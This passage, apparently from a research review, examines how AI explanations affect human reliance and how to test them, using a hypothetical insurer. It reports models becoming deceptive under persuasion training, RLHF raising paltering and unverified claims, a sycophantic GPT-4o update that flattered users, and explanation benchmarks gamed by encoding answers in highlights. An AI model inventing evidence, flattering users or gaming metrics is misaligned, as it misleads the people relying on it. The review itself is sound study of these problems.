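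*Machine Bullshit* (2025) later found similar effects in how models write. RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect satisfaction rating to more than 80%, a 48% increase. In a marketplace test, it also increased all four kinds of misleading language the researchers measured: empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with true statements). Chandna and colleagues doubt the earlier experiment but accept that training on users' feedback has produced misleading behaviour in real products. The best-known case is a 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o.

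### Training models only to persuade

*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, October 2026) isolated the effect of persuasion by rewarding models almost entirely for changing a listener's mind. Language models played the prosecutor in historical trials from London's Old Bailey court. The researchers gave them a fixed list of evidence and never told them to lie. Another model played the juror and gave its probability of conviction after each speech.

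Training made the prosecutors far more persuasive. The smaller of the two main models raised the probability of conviction by 49 points before training and 86 points after it, with a sceptical juror who started at 10%. But the number of invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. The models also used over 25% more kinds of distortion and pressure in each trial. Invented claims also became more common in two situations the models hadn't trained on, selling a house and giving nutrition advice.

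False evidence, distortion, pressure and logical argument were among the tactics most strongly associated with changes in the juror's belief. The reward did not depend on whether the persuasion was honest. This lends some support to the assumption in the insurer's model that persuasiveness has a drawback.

Some of the invented claims weren't deliberate. As training went on, the models became worse at recognising that such claims were false, so a product team shouldn't rely on asking a model whether its own explanation is true.

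Wei and colleagues tried several remedies:

- Telling the models which tactics to avoid, or first training them on honest examples, helped at the start, but much of the benefit disappeared during persuasion training.
- Training the models to detect invented claims made them almost perfect at detecting them but hardly changed how often they used dishonest tactics.
- Penalising dishonest tactics reduced them by 55% to 72%. It also made training less effective, with belief shifts growing by 26% to 49%, compared with roughly 76% and 132% for the two models trained without penalties.

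A designer of explanations may not mind that last cost, since persuasiveness is only useful when the advice is right.

The juror was an AI model, so the study doesn't show that people would have believed the inventions. The same model also identified the dishonest tactics, and the prosecutors were small models. Unlike most explanation systems, the prosecutors had to argue for conviction whatever the truth, while the insurer's system would usually be explaining correct advice.

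### Reaching the same result by honest testing

Lakkaraju and Bastani set out to mislead people, but an honest company could end up with the same explanation. Suppose a maker of bail software shows judges a dozen accurate summaries of its model and keeps the one that earns the most trust. If judges react like the law students, the company will reject every summary that mentions race and unintentionally ship one that hides the model's use of it. An investigator looking for bad intentions would find none, so an audit needs to test how the explanation affects decisions.

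Experiments directly support several parts of this argument. Lakkaraju and Bastani showed that accurate summaries can make people trust a model they would otherwise reject, and Li and Yin showed that tuning explanations changes real people's decisions. Wen and colleagues showed that people accepted more wrong answers from models trained for approval, but their set-up gave the reading models little chance to learn the right answers.

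The claim that ordinary product testing leads to worse decisions is an inference from the selection model and from experiments that compared a handful of designs. Those experiments had conflicting results. People in the meal-fat experiment trusted the design that left them worse at catching mistakes, but in the newer law-school experiment the most trusted design was also the best.

In a direct test, researchers would measure users' trust in many explanation designs, choose some designs for high trust and others at random, and compare the decisions new users make with each group. The result would also depend on how extensively the researchers had searched for trusted designs.

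### When the target is an automatic score

A team that distrusts ratings might choose explanations by an automatic measure of faithfulness instead, but these measures can also become unreliable when explanations are optimised for them. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023) examines explanations that highlight words in a text. One popular measure is how much the model's confidence drops when the highlighted words are removed. A large drop is supposed to show that the model relied on those words.

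Texts with words missing look different from ordinary texts, so software can detect test texts and respond differently to them. Hsia and colleagues used this to raise one system's score on film reviews from 0.18 to 0.89 without changing its predictions or highlighted words on the original reviews, so users would have seen no difference.

They also defeated a second benchmark whose designers had tried to prevent cheating. An explanation could score perfectly by encoding the answer in what it highlighted, such as a full stop for a positive review and a comma for a negative one.

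Hsia and colleagues inflated the scores on purpose, so their results don't show how often this happens by accident. But with the same trick, randomly highlighted words scored 0.65 on the film reviews, while the best genuine method scored 0.38 without it. A buyer who ranked suppliers by this measure could have chosen random highlights over a real explanation.

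## Designing explanations for better decisions

A team can design explanations to improve decisions instead of choosing them by trust ratings or automatic scores. Researchers have tried several approaches, and each has a drawback.

| Approach | How it works | What it gained | What it cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making users think first | Users must decide, wait or click before they see the advice | People followed 48% of wrong advice instead of 64% | Up to 30 seconds a case, a system that felt more complex, and probably more mistakes when the advice was right |
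| Adapting to trust | The system defends its advice when trust is low and questions it when trust is high | Up to 20% better accuracy at those moments | A trust rating after every case, and a short wait in some versions |
| Showing limits and uncertainty | Users learn where the system is weak or how sure it is | No reliable gain in accuracy | Less checking, or more agreement with the AI, depending on the version |
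| Training on decisions | Software learns to write explanations that lead people to the right answer | 63.7% accuracy, against 51.0% to 55.1% with other training | More than 21,000 recorded decisions, and a risk of steering users |

### Making users think first

A cognitive forcing function is a feature that interrupts users so that they think about a case before accepting the advice. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three of them on 199 online workers. For each photograph of a meal, participants picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a low-carbohydrate substitute with a similar flavour. A simulated AI picked the right ingredient 75% of the time. For each substitute it suggested, it showed how much carbohydrate the swap would save and how similar it would taste.

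The first of three forcing designs hid the advice until people clicked a button. The second had them decide before seeing the advice and then let them change their answer. The third made them wait 30 seconds while a message claimed that the AI was processing the image. Two ordinary designs showed the advice and explanation immediately, and one of these also showed the AI's confidence when it was low. The first three rows below cover people's choice of which ingredient to remove.

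| | No AI | Immediate explanation | Forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right on all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Trust (1 to 5) | – | 3.91 | 3.72 |
| Would like to use the system often (1 to 5) | 3.13 | 3.78 | 3.62 |
| Found the system complex (1 to 5) | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |

Forcing more than tripled the share of correct answers when the AI was wrong, although people with no AI still did far better on those meals. It did not improve overall accuracy. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people answered correctly about 72% of the time with immediate explanations and 67% with forcing. That five-point loss is a rough estimate, but it would explain what offset the gain.

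A team guided by satisfaction would have dropped the forcing designs, because people rated immediate explanations better on trust, willingness to use the system and complexity. Overall accuracy differed by only one point, too little to overrule those ratings. The team would have missed that people with immediate explanations were right on only 8% of the meals the AI got wrong.

The paper's abstract claims that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, but the results support a weaker claim. Of the three ratings in the table, only complexity differed significantly between forcing designs and immediate explanations, and the three forcing designs did not differ clearly from one another. But people who trusted or liked the system more did tend to do worse when the AI was wrong.

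Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* describes an analysis of more than 100 studies in which Louise David and colleagues found that people prefer to avoid mental effort. But effort may not explain the lower ratings, because Buçinca and colleagues' participants found the task about equally difficult with forcing and with immediate explanations. The fall in trust and liking came from the half who most enjoy thinking hard, whose trust dropped from 3.89 to 3.56. Perhaps they would have thought about the meal anyway and resented the obstacle.

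The other half trusted the AI equally under both kinds of design. When the AI's advice was wrong, forcing raised how often they chose the right ingredient from 9% to 26%, almost as big a rise as among the keen thinkers. But only the keen thinkers became significantly better at getting both the ingredient and its substitute right. Buçinca and colleagues therefore warn that forcing could widen the gap between people who enjoy mental effort and people who don't.

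They suggest using forcing only on the cases where it is likely to help. For example, the insurer's system is right on 95% of windscreen claims and 60% of water-damage claims. If forcing affects claims handlers as it did the online workers, their accuracy would fall by 5 points when the advice is right and rise by 19 points when it is wrong. Handlers would then make about 4 more mistakes per 100 windscreen claims and about 5 fewer per 100 water-damage claims. Using forcing only on water-damage claims would also save time, since a 30-second wait on every claim adds more than eight hours per thousand claims.

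Later results are less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, cites an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on psychiatric judgements about the risk of violence, particularly among people who don't enjoy thinking hard. In another study it describes, people saw only part of the AI's solution, so that they would have to work out the rest. They relied on wrong answers less than people given no explanation, but more than people shown the complete solution.

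The kind of thinking a design requires may also matter. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors. One group answered questions about the plan's assumptions, another considered what would happen if a key step changed, a third did both, and a fourth did neither.

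People missed the fewest errors with the assumption questions and the most with the what-if questions, but neither group differed clearly from people who had no questions. Participants rated the two types of questions together as the most helpful, but the combination did not significantly reduce over-reliance either. The evidence for the assumption questions is also inconsistent. They produced the highest raw accuracy, but after adjusting for differences between participants and tasks, people who answered them had less than half the odds of being right of people who had no questions.

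### Adapting explanations to the user's trust

Forcing everyone to slow down treats users who accept too much AI advice the same as users who reject too much. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) tried giving each group a different explanation.

The participants were members of the public answering school science questions and doctors choosing between possible diagnoses. Each person worked through 30 problems. For each problem, they answered alone, saw a simulated AI's answer and its stated confidence, gave a final answer and then learned the right one. After each problem, they rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10, and the system used only that rating to estimate their trust on the next problem.

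Without adaptation, doctors with high trust accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when their trust was lower. Doctors with low trust rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% when their trust was higher.

In the adaptive version, a rating below 5 triggered three or four sentences supporting the AI's answer. A rating above 8 triggered a counter-explanation with one or two reasons the answer might be wrong. The ranges below cover the different tasks and AI systems.

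| | Supporting explanation at low trust | Counter-explanation at high trust |
|---|---|---|
| Rejection of right advice | Fell by 13–31% | – |
| Acceptance of wrong advice | – | Fell by 10–23% |
| Total inappropriate reliance | Fell by 9–38% | Fell by 19–36% |
| Accuracy of final decisions | Rose by 10–19% | Rose by 8–20% |

The headline gains of 38% and 20% come only from problems where the person's first answer differed from the AI's and the person's trust in it was very low or very high. The gains were smaller across all problems where the answers differed, regardless of trust.

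"Total inappropriate reliance" adds the share of right advice that people rejected to the share of wrong advice they accepted. It therefore equals 100% minus discrimination, measured on disagreements only. In a further trial, a real language model helped people with the science questions and used both kinds of explanation. At moments of low or high trust, total inappropriate reliance was 83.5% without the adaptive explanations and 68.2% with them. Discrimination therefore nearly doubled, from 16.5 to 31.8 points. Accuracy also rose, from 58.4% to 67.8%.

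When the explanations appeared seems to have mattered. Supporting explanations on every problem made the doctors less accurate. Constant counter-explanations made people with high trust do worse when the AI was overconfident. Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that people paid less attention to counter-explanations they saw every time. This complicates Palod and colleagues' finding that school-leavers apparently benefited from always seeing arguments for and against.

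These findings are tentative, partly because each group had only 20 or 30 people. People who saw a supporting explanation also had to wait 15 seconds before making their final decision, so some of the benefit may have come from the pause. A 10-second pause with no explanation reduced over-reliance when trust was high, but a message saying "AI is thinking" did not help when trust was low. The explanations could also change people's later trust ratings, and so affect which moments were compared.

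Few workplaces could copy the set-up. Participants learned the right answer after every problem, while claims handlers may wait months. Asking handlers to rate their trust after every claim would also be tedious. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to infer trust from things like the AI's recent accuracy, but this worked poorly. None of their five methods had an F-score above 0.5 out of 1 for spotting moments of very low or very high trust.

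High trust can be justified. A handler who rates her trust in the system at 9 out of 10 on windscreen claims is about right, and a counter-explanation on each one would waste her time. Srinivasan and Thomason acknowledge this and suggest comparing trust with the system's real accuracy. The insurer could do so without trust ratings, by using past audits to find the types of claim on which handlers accept too much or too little advice.

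Adaptation also gives the system a way to manipulate people, because it gives the strongest arguments for its advice when a user is doubtful, even if the doubt is justified. Srinivasan and Thomason recommend telling users that the system is tracking their trust. At least the trust rating is used here only to trigger the adaptation, not as a target, so nobody gains by raising it.

### Showing limits and uncertainty

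A simpler option is to tell everyone how reliable the advice is. Microsoft (2024) reviewed about 50 papers and listed ways to reduce over-reliance, including first-person expressions of uncertainty, explanations that help users verify an answer, and critiques that an AI writes of its own output. Two experiments published in May 2026 show that how reliability is communicated makes a large difference, and that more detail or honesty does not guarantee better decisions.

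In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) had 192 people answer eight difficult medical questions with help from a language model that was wrong on half of them. Everyone saw the same answers from the model. One group saw no uncertainty information, and another saw a single uncertainty bar for the whole answer. A third saw a diagram of the claims for and against the answer, with an uncertainty score for each step. The fourth saw the answer with uncertain words highlighted in red. Everyone could open links or search the web.

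| Uncertainty shown for | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 82.7% | 51.7% | 31.0 points | 65.7% |
| The whole answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 21.5 points | 61.7% |
| Each reasoning step | 82.0% | 51.9% | 30.1 points | 64.6% |
| Each word | 88.6% | 57.3% | 31.3 points | 64.8% |

Highlighting uncertain words in red as a warning made people agree with the AI more, whether its answer was right or wrong. Perhaps the unmarked words looked safe, but the experiment didn't test this. People shown the single bar discriminated least between right and wrong answers, though the differences in discrimination and accuracy could be due to chance.

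People who saw the step-by-step diagram opened links on about 32% of questions, compared with 56% for people who saw no uncertainty information. They also searched the web less often and felt less sure of their own answers. One participant saw no need to verify because the AI seemed to have summarised all the key information. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram let people judge reliability without outside sources, which would have saved them effort without making them more accurate.

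The quality of the uncertainty scores limits how much any display can help users. A warning helps users tell good answers from bad only if it is stronger on the bad ones, but language models are often confident when wrong. Villavicencio and colleagues deliberately kept this flaw to reflect current practice. They also calculated the scores differently for each display, so their comparison didn't isolate the effect of the level of detail.

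In the other experiment, some people learned about a system's weaknesses before they used it. For *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) showed 418 people in the UK an AI's assessments of 15 skin lesions. Each came with a melanoma score, a score for how reliable the prediction was and a map of the areas that had influenced it. During the introduction, some people saw no example predictions, while others saw examples of confident predictions, unconfident ones or both. One group saw both and also learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the AI's prediction.

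Learning about this weakness did not make people more suspicious. Their average trust in individual predictions was about 73 out of 100, compared with 67 for people who saw no examples. A team trying to raise trust could not credit this difference to candour, because the people who learned of the weakness had also seen examples. Their trust did not differ clearly from that of people who saw both kinds of example without the warning.

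Whether the disclosure improved trust calibration depended on the benchmark. Ventura and colleagues compared people's trust with six measures of the AI's performance, including overall accuracy and the share of melanomas it caught. Only three of these comparisons showed a significant difference between the group that learned of the weakness and the group that saw no examples. Trust also did not become better calibrated over the 15 cases, which is unsurprising because participants saw the AI's predictions but not the true diagnoses.

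The particular cases people saw affected calibration far more than the introduction did. But participants rated predictions without making a diagnosis, so the study can't show whether the warning would have improved decisions. A more useful warning for claims handlers would probably identify the claims to check, such as those with blurred photographs, instead of stating that the system can be unstable.

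### Training explanations on human decisions

The approaches so far start with a designer's idea of what should help. In *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (October 2026), Shu, Guo and colleagues instead use training to search for explanations that lead people to the right answer. They apply this method to judging whether a person or an AI wrote a short social-media post, a task people find very hard.

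They collected 2,260 Reddit posts from before ChatGPT's release and had a language model summarise each one and write a new post from the summary. The explanations were short lists of hints, such as "Look for em dashes", which never stated a verdict. Training then had three steps:

1. Volunteers judged posts with hints written by three leading language models. Over four months, 2,452 people made 21,263 decisions. They were right 51.3% of the time, hardly better than guessing.
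2. The researchers trained a predictor on these decisions. Given a post and a set of hints, it estimated the chance that a person would answer "AI". It correctly predicted 71.0% of individual decisions on posts it hadn't seen. The researchers put the best possible score at 72.9%, because people disagree even when they see the same post and hints.
3. They trained an open model, Qwen 3.6, to write better hints. For each new post it wrote eight sets of hints, and the predictor estimated how likely each set was to produce a correct decision. Training moved the model towards the sets that scored above the average of the eight.

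The reward for a hint is 1 + log q, with a floor of −5, where q is the predicted chance that a person given the hint decides correctly. A hint earns about 0.9 if q is 90%, about 0.3 if it is 50%, and about −1.3 if it is 10%. The logarithm therefore penalises hints that are very likely to mislead people much more than it rewards small improvements in good ones. Small penalties also discouraged long hints and large departures from the original model.

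The researchers then randomly assigned 693 new participants to receive hints from one of four versions of the model. The percentages below are estimates adjusted for differences between participants and posts.

| What the training rewarded | Overall accuracy | Posts by people | Posts by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted human decisions | 63.7% | 66.6% | 60.7% |
| Predicted decisions of a simulated person | 55.1% | 61.8% | 48.2% |
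| The model's own correct verdicts | 54.6% | 61.0% | 48.1% |
| An AI judge's preferences | 51.0% | 57.6% | 44.3% |

The comparison with simulated decisions is the most informative because the two versions differed only in whose decisions trained the predictor. Performance fell by 8.6 points when a language model's decisions replaced those of real people. The simulated people were right 76.4% of the time, so their decisions contained little information about which hints confuse real readers. A team that tests its explanations on an AI to save money may therefore miss the hints that mislead people.

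### What the training result leaves open

The 12.7-point gap between training on decisions and training on preferences is indirect evidence against optimising for user approval, because the preferences came from an AI judge. The judge picked the hints it rated clearest and most useful. For AI-written posts, it chose hints that suggested a human author 83.6% of the time. Real users might have chosen differently. The preference version also used a different training method, which may account for part of the gap.

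The trial shows that the new hints were better than three alternatives, but no group worked without explanations, so it doesn't show whether the new hints were better than none. The 51.3% from the earlier data collection can't serve as a baseline, since those people saw hints too. Perhaps the new hints helped, or perhaps the other versions misled people who would have done better alone.

The predictor is itself a proxy, so Goodhart's law applies to it. Qwen could have learned to write hints that scored highly on the predictor but didn't help people. The trial is good evidence that this didn't happen much, because the gain appeared with real participants and new posts. But the trial tested only one amount of training, and with harder optimisation Qwen might learn to exploit the predictor's errors. People who used the hints for months might also start to respond differently from those in the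 original data.

The most serious problem is that the reward does not distinguish between helping people judge and steering them to the right answer. The hints never state a verdict, but their wording can imply one. The decision-trained model generated a hint to look for "carefully balanced disclaimers" and "emotionally calibrated appeals" in an AI-written post in which a student asks for help building a computer processor. The preference-trained model's hint for the same post was to look for "emotional authenticity". In the original data, people were right about AI-written posts 65.3% of the time when the hints suggested an AI author, and 37.3% when they suggested a human.

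Steering alone could produce the main result. Suppose the hints contain a hidden verdict that is right 85% of the time, and readers follow it 70% of the time whether it is right or wrong. Readers would then be right on 0.85 × 0.70 + 0.15 × 0.30 = 64% of posts, almost exactly the trial's figure, with zero discrimination between right and wrong verdicts. A hidden verdict could plausibly be that accurate, because the version of Qwen trained to give its own verdicts was right on 85.7% of test posts.

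The published results can't rule this out, since they separate posts by author and not by whether the hints pointed to the right answer. Shu and colleagues designed the hints to send readers back to the text, where they can easily confirm that a quoted phrase appears. But finding the phrase doesn't show who wrote the post, so readers can't use the hints to verify the answer in Fok and Weld's sense. Li and Yin had already used a model of human behaviour to steer people towards whatever answer they chose. Here the chosen answer was the right one, so the steering was useful, but steering people to an answer isn't the same as helping them understand it.

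Whether that matters depends on the person's role. If the insurer only wants accurate decisions, steering is harmless, but an accurate system could do even better deciding alone. In the detection task, Qwen alone was about 22 points more accurate than people using the best hints. If the handler is there to catch the system's mistakes, steering defeats the purpose, because she will follow a wrong hint as readily as a right one.

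An insurer using this method should also avoid training mostly on cases where the system's advice is right, because the model can then earn a higher reward just by persuading handlers to accept everything. Training on equal numbers of right and wrong recommendations would remove that incentive. Accuracy would then equal one half plus half of discrimination (the acceptance rate for right advice minus the rate for wrong advice), so explanations that raise both rates equally would earn no extra reward.

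## Testing an explanation before release and monitoring it afterwards

None of these designs has worked reliably enough to release without testing. A useful test measures what users do with right and wrong advice, and the team decides what counts as success before it sees the results.

### The test, step by step

The insurer could test a new explanation like this:

1. Put a price on each kind of mistake. Suppose that accepting wrong advice costs an average of £600 and rejecting right advice costs £200.
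2. Collect past claims with known right answers, including some on which the system was wrong. Use the system's own mistakes, because invented ones may be easier to spot.
3. Assign claims handlers at random to three groups. One sees only the advice, another also sees the new explanation, and the third sees the advice with a contentless explanation of the same length.
4. Record how often each group accepts right advice and how often it accepts wrong advice.
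5. Write down the rule for passing before the first handler starts.

Pricing the mistakes comes first because it can reverse the result. In the insurer's earlier trial, with a system that was right 80% of the time, handlers made more accurate decisions with the trusted design than with no explanation. But at the prices above, their mistakes would cost £11,800 per 100 claims with the trusted design, £9,400 with no explanation and £6,000 with the discriminating design.

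The advice-only group isolates the effect of the explanation. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026), a paper on using AI models in place of human participants, compares explained advice with no AI advice at all, and acknowledges that this measures the combined effect of the advice and the explanation. If the insurer made the same comparison, good advice could make a useless explanation look helpful.

The contentless explanation serves the same purpose as the placebic ones in Eiband and colleagues' nutrition app. If both explanations raise handlers' acceptance of right and wrong advice alike by 10 percentage points, handlers are probably responding only to the presence of the new explanation.

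A car-pricing experiment shows why teams should record acceptance of right advice and acceptance of wrong advice separately. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, had 240 people judge used-car prices with an AI that was right 75% of the time. Written explanations raised acceptance of right advice from 69.9% to 74.6%, and decisions became more accurate. But people overrode only about 38% to 40% of the wrong advice, with or without explanations. A team that recorded only accuracy could have concluded that the explanations helped people catch the AI's mistakes.

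The same experiment offers a way to test a single feature of an explanation. Some participants saw what the AI had concluded from the photographs and, separately, from the car's specifications. The researchers chose the cars so that the AI was right equally often whether or not these two assessments agreed. People still followed the advice more when they saw the assessments agree, and seeing them disagree didn't change their decisions. In a real product, agreement might be a good sign that the advice is right. But a team that suspects a feature persuades users whether or not the advice is right can choose test cases in the same way and check whether the feature still affects how often users accept the advice.

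### Should users decide before seeing the advice?

In a one-step test, users see the advice from the start. In a two-step test, like Schemmer and colleagues' hotel-review experiment, they decide once before seeing the advice and again afterwards.

Earlier studies mostly favoured a two-step process in which people make their own decision before seeing the AI's advice. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) cites a large experiment by Green and Chen in which deciding first improved the joint performance of people and AI. Buçinca and colleagues' forcing designs, one of which had people decide first, reduced how often people followed wrong advice.

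Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Trust is the Same*, found the opposite. They asked 298 people to imagine working in a university's student support office and to judge whether each of 15 students would graduate or drop out. A simulated AI predicted each student's outcome and was wrong about four. About half the participants also saw the three facts about each student that best supported the prediction. Nobody learned during the task whether a decision was right.

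People who decided first accepted more of the wrong predictions. Their odds of accepting one were about 1.6 times as high, which would take someone who normally accepts 45% of wrong advice to about 56%. Explanations made no significant difference to this, but their effect on trust depended on the workflow:

| Average trust (1 to 5) | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Advice shown from the start | 3.25 | 3.09 |
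| Own decision first | 3.20 | 3.34 |

A team choosing by trust would therefore have dropped the explanation after a one-step test and kept it after a two-step test. Either choice would have had little basis in people's decisions, because trust had a correlation of only 0.25 with how often people agreed with the AI and so accounted for about 6% of the variation in agreement between people.

The rise in over-reliance may not occur in other settings, because everyone saw the same four wrong predictions and the scenario was imaginary. It also surprised Spillner and colleagues, who had expected people who didn't care much about the task to stick to their first answer.

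Whichever direction the effect takes, they advise testing a design in the workflow that people will use, and reserving two-step tests for learning how users' own judgement complements the AI's. The insurer's handlers see the advice as soon as they open a claim, so the main test should show it then too.

### How many people the test needs

Suppose the insurer hopes that the new explanation will cut acceptance of wrong advice from 45% to 30%. It wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall of that size (80% power) at the usual 5% significance threshold. If every judgement were independent, each group would need this many judgements of wrong advice:

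(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.45 × 0.55 + 0.30 × 0.70) / 0.15² ≈ 160

The 1.96 comes from the significance threshold and the 0.84 from the power. The second bracket measures how much the judgements vary, and 0.15 is the difference to detect.

Judgements by the same person are not independent, because some handlers accept nearly all advice and others accept little. The intraclass correlation is the share of the variation that comes from differences between people. If it is 0.1 and each handler judges eight pieces of wrong advice, the number of judgements needed rises by a factor of 1 + (8 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.7. Each group then needs about 270 judgements, or 34 handlers. If the system is right 80% of the time, each handler must review 40 claims to see eight mistakes.

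| Wrong advice per person | People per group | Claims per person |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 64 | 15 |
| 8 | 34 | 40 |
| 20 | 24 | 100 |

Each extra claim adds less power than the one before, and with this correlation a group of 16 or fewer could never reach 80% power, however many claims they reviewed. Many of the experiments described so far had groups of 10 to 25 people, which is one reason their results on wrong advice were often uncertain.

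A company with few handlers could show each of them both designs, on different claims and in random order. Differences between handlers then largely cancel out. But handlers may carry habits from one design to the next, as the fraud analysts may have done when they saw every version in sequence.

It takes many more people to show that an explanation is harmless. To rule out a 10-point rise in acceptance of wrong advice from a starting rate of 45%, the insurer would need about 65 people per group, assuming the same power, eight pieces of wrong advice per person and a one-sided 5% threshold. Ruling out a 5-point rise would take about 260 per group. A small trial that finds "no significant increase in over-reliance" is therefore weak evidence that an explanation is harmless.

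Adding extra mistakes would shorten the test. If half the advice were wrong, each handler would see eight mistakes in 16 claims instead of 40. But people treat a system differently after seeing it fail more often. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) had 577 Americans watch an AI tool attempt ten diagrams, with one, three or five failures. Participants then bid to use the tool on new diagrams, earning 50 cents whenever it succeeded. The average bid was 27 cents after one failure, 24 after three and 21 after five.

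A bid measures willingness to use a tool, which isn't the same as accepting a particular piece of advice. Still, handlers will probably be more suspicious in a test with extra mistakes than they would be at work, so the test may make an explanation look safer than it is. The insurer could run the main test with extra mistakes and give a smaller group the real error rate. If that group accepts a much larger share of the wrong advice it sees, the main test's results don't apply to everyday use.

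### Reading the results

Trust ratings are still worth collecting, because comparing them with discrimination shows what a survey would have missed. There are four patterns to look for:

| | Discrimination rises | Discrimination falls |
|---|---|---|
| Trust rises | People like the explanation and judge advice better, as with ChatGPT-5's explanations in the newer law-school experiment. Release it if mistakes also cost less. | The explanation persuades more than it informs, like the rule-like explanations in the meal-fat experiment. Reject it, however popular it is. |
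| Trust stays flat | A survey would have missed the benefit. The highlighted words in Schemmer and colleagues' hotel-review experiment may be an example. | A survey would have missed the harm. Li and Yin's explanations tuned for bias come close, since they made decisions less fair without changing trust. |

*Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) gives an example of rising discrimination between correct and incorrect claims. It tested citations that linked a chatbot's claims about data to the steps of its analysis. In one online experiment, people tended to rate correct claims as more accurate with citations than with no explanation. In another, they tended to rate incorrect claims as less accurate with citations. Showing the underlying code worked less well on incorrect claims, presumably because code is harder to read. These results are accuracy ratings,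 so a team would still need to check that decisions improved.

An explanation can raise discrimination and still make handlers less accurate. Suppose it makes them warier, so that they accept 60% of right advice instead of 75%, and 20% of wrong advice instead of 45%. Discrimination rises from 30 to 40 points, but if the AI is right 80% of the time, the handlers' own accuracy falls from 71% to 64%. With the insurer's costs, the explanation is still slightly better than none, because mistakes cost £8,800 per 100 claims instead of £9,400. If both kinds of mistake cost the same, the explanation is clearly worse than none.

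### Setting the pass rule in advance

If a team wants to release an explanation and has tested it on many measures, it can usually find one that supports release. If it checks ten unrelated measures at the 5% threshold and the explanation affects none of them, there is still about a 40% chance that at least one will show a significant difference.

The insurer might set a rule that the explanation passes if mistakes reliably cost less with it than with either the advice alone or the contentless explanation, and if the test rules out a rise of more than 10 points in acceptance of wrong advice. The insurer should also decide in advance what to do if the result is unclear. Showing the advice alone is a sensible default, since nobody has to write or read an explanation.

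The team also needs to agree how much weight to give warnings that don't come with numbers. OpenAI faced this problem with an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, as it described in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy (excessive eagerness to please).

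Before the release, OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of the evaluations used to approve a release measured sycophancy, so the testers had no score to support their concern. OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users. It finished the rollout on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing the update three days later. The model had been flattering people, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse.

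OpenAI said the release was "the wrong call". It has since committed to blocking releases when testers judge that there are problems such as deception or unreliability, even if user trials look good.

This case concerned the model's answers in general, not explanations of advice. OpenAI didn't report whether users made worse decisions and couldn't say how much each change had contributed. But it is a documented case of a company letting approval data outweigh its own testers' doubts. A company could likewise let the results of a seven-point trust survey outweigh a claims handler's comment that a paragraph "sounds too sure".

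### Why usage and override rates mislead after release

Once an explanation is in use, the easiest things to measure are how often people use the system, how satisfied they are and how often they override it. Usage can be high because managers require it or because accepting advice is quicker than checking it. Satisfaction is a flawed measure after release for the same reasons as before.

The override rate has the same flaw as the agreement rate because it is the same measure in reverse, even though it records decisions. Suppose the insurer releases the trusted design, with which handlers accept 90% of right advice and 85% of wrong advice, and the system's accuracy then falls from 80% to 60%. If the handlers' habits don't change, the accuracy of their decisions drops from 75% to 60%, but the override rate rises only from 11% to 12%, so a manager watching it would see nothing wrong.

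The same fall in accuracy can make a harmless design harmful, because accepting more advice helps only when enough of it is right. The trusted design's break-even accuracy of about 73% assumed that all mistakes cost the same. With the insurer's costs, it is about 89%, so a design that passed when the system was right 92% of the time could start losing money after a fairly small decline.

Accuracy can also fall without any change to the system. The insurer's system is right on 95% of windscreen claims and 60% of water-damage claims, so its overall accuracy is 80% when 57% of claims are for windscreens. After a wet winter that share might drop to 30%, and overall accuracy would fall to about 71%.

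The insurer therefore needs to keep measuring the system's accuracy by having experts review a random sample of claims. A sample of 500 would measure accuracy to within about 3.5 percentage points. It must include claims on which the handler accepted the advice, because experts who review only disputed claims will never see the fraudulent ones that the system approved and the handler paid.

### Seeding cases with known answers

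An audit of real claims can take months. The insurer can monitor handlers faster by mixing seeded cases into their work. These are old claims with known answers, some shown with wrong advice. If 34 handlers each judged ten pieces of wrong advice a month, the insurer could estimate how often they accept it overall to within about 7 percentage points.

Adding test cases with known answers can change how people judge the real cases. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment on DiagnosUs, a platform where people compete to classify medical images. The 290 participants looked for cancerous white blood cells. A third of the images had known answers, which participants saw after responding. They got no feedback on the rest, of which 20% were always cancerous.

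When 20% of the known-answer images were also cancerous, people missed roughly 35% to 40% of the cancerous cells among the other images and raised false alarms on 10% to 15% of the healthy ones. When the researchers increased the cancerous share of the known-answer images to 50% and left the other images unchanged, people missed fewer cancerous cells and raised more false alarms.

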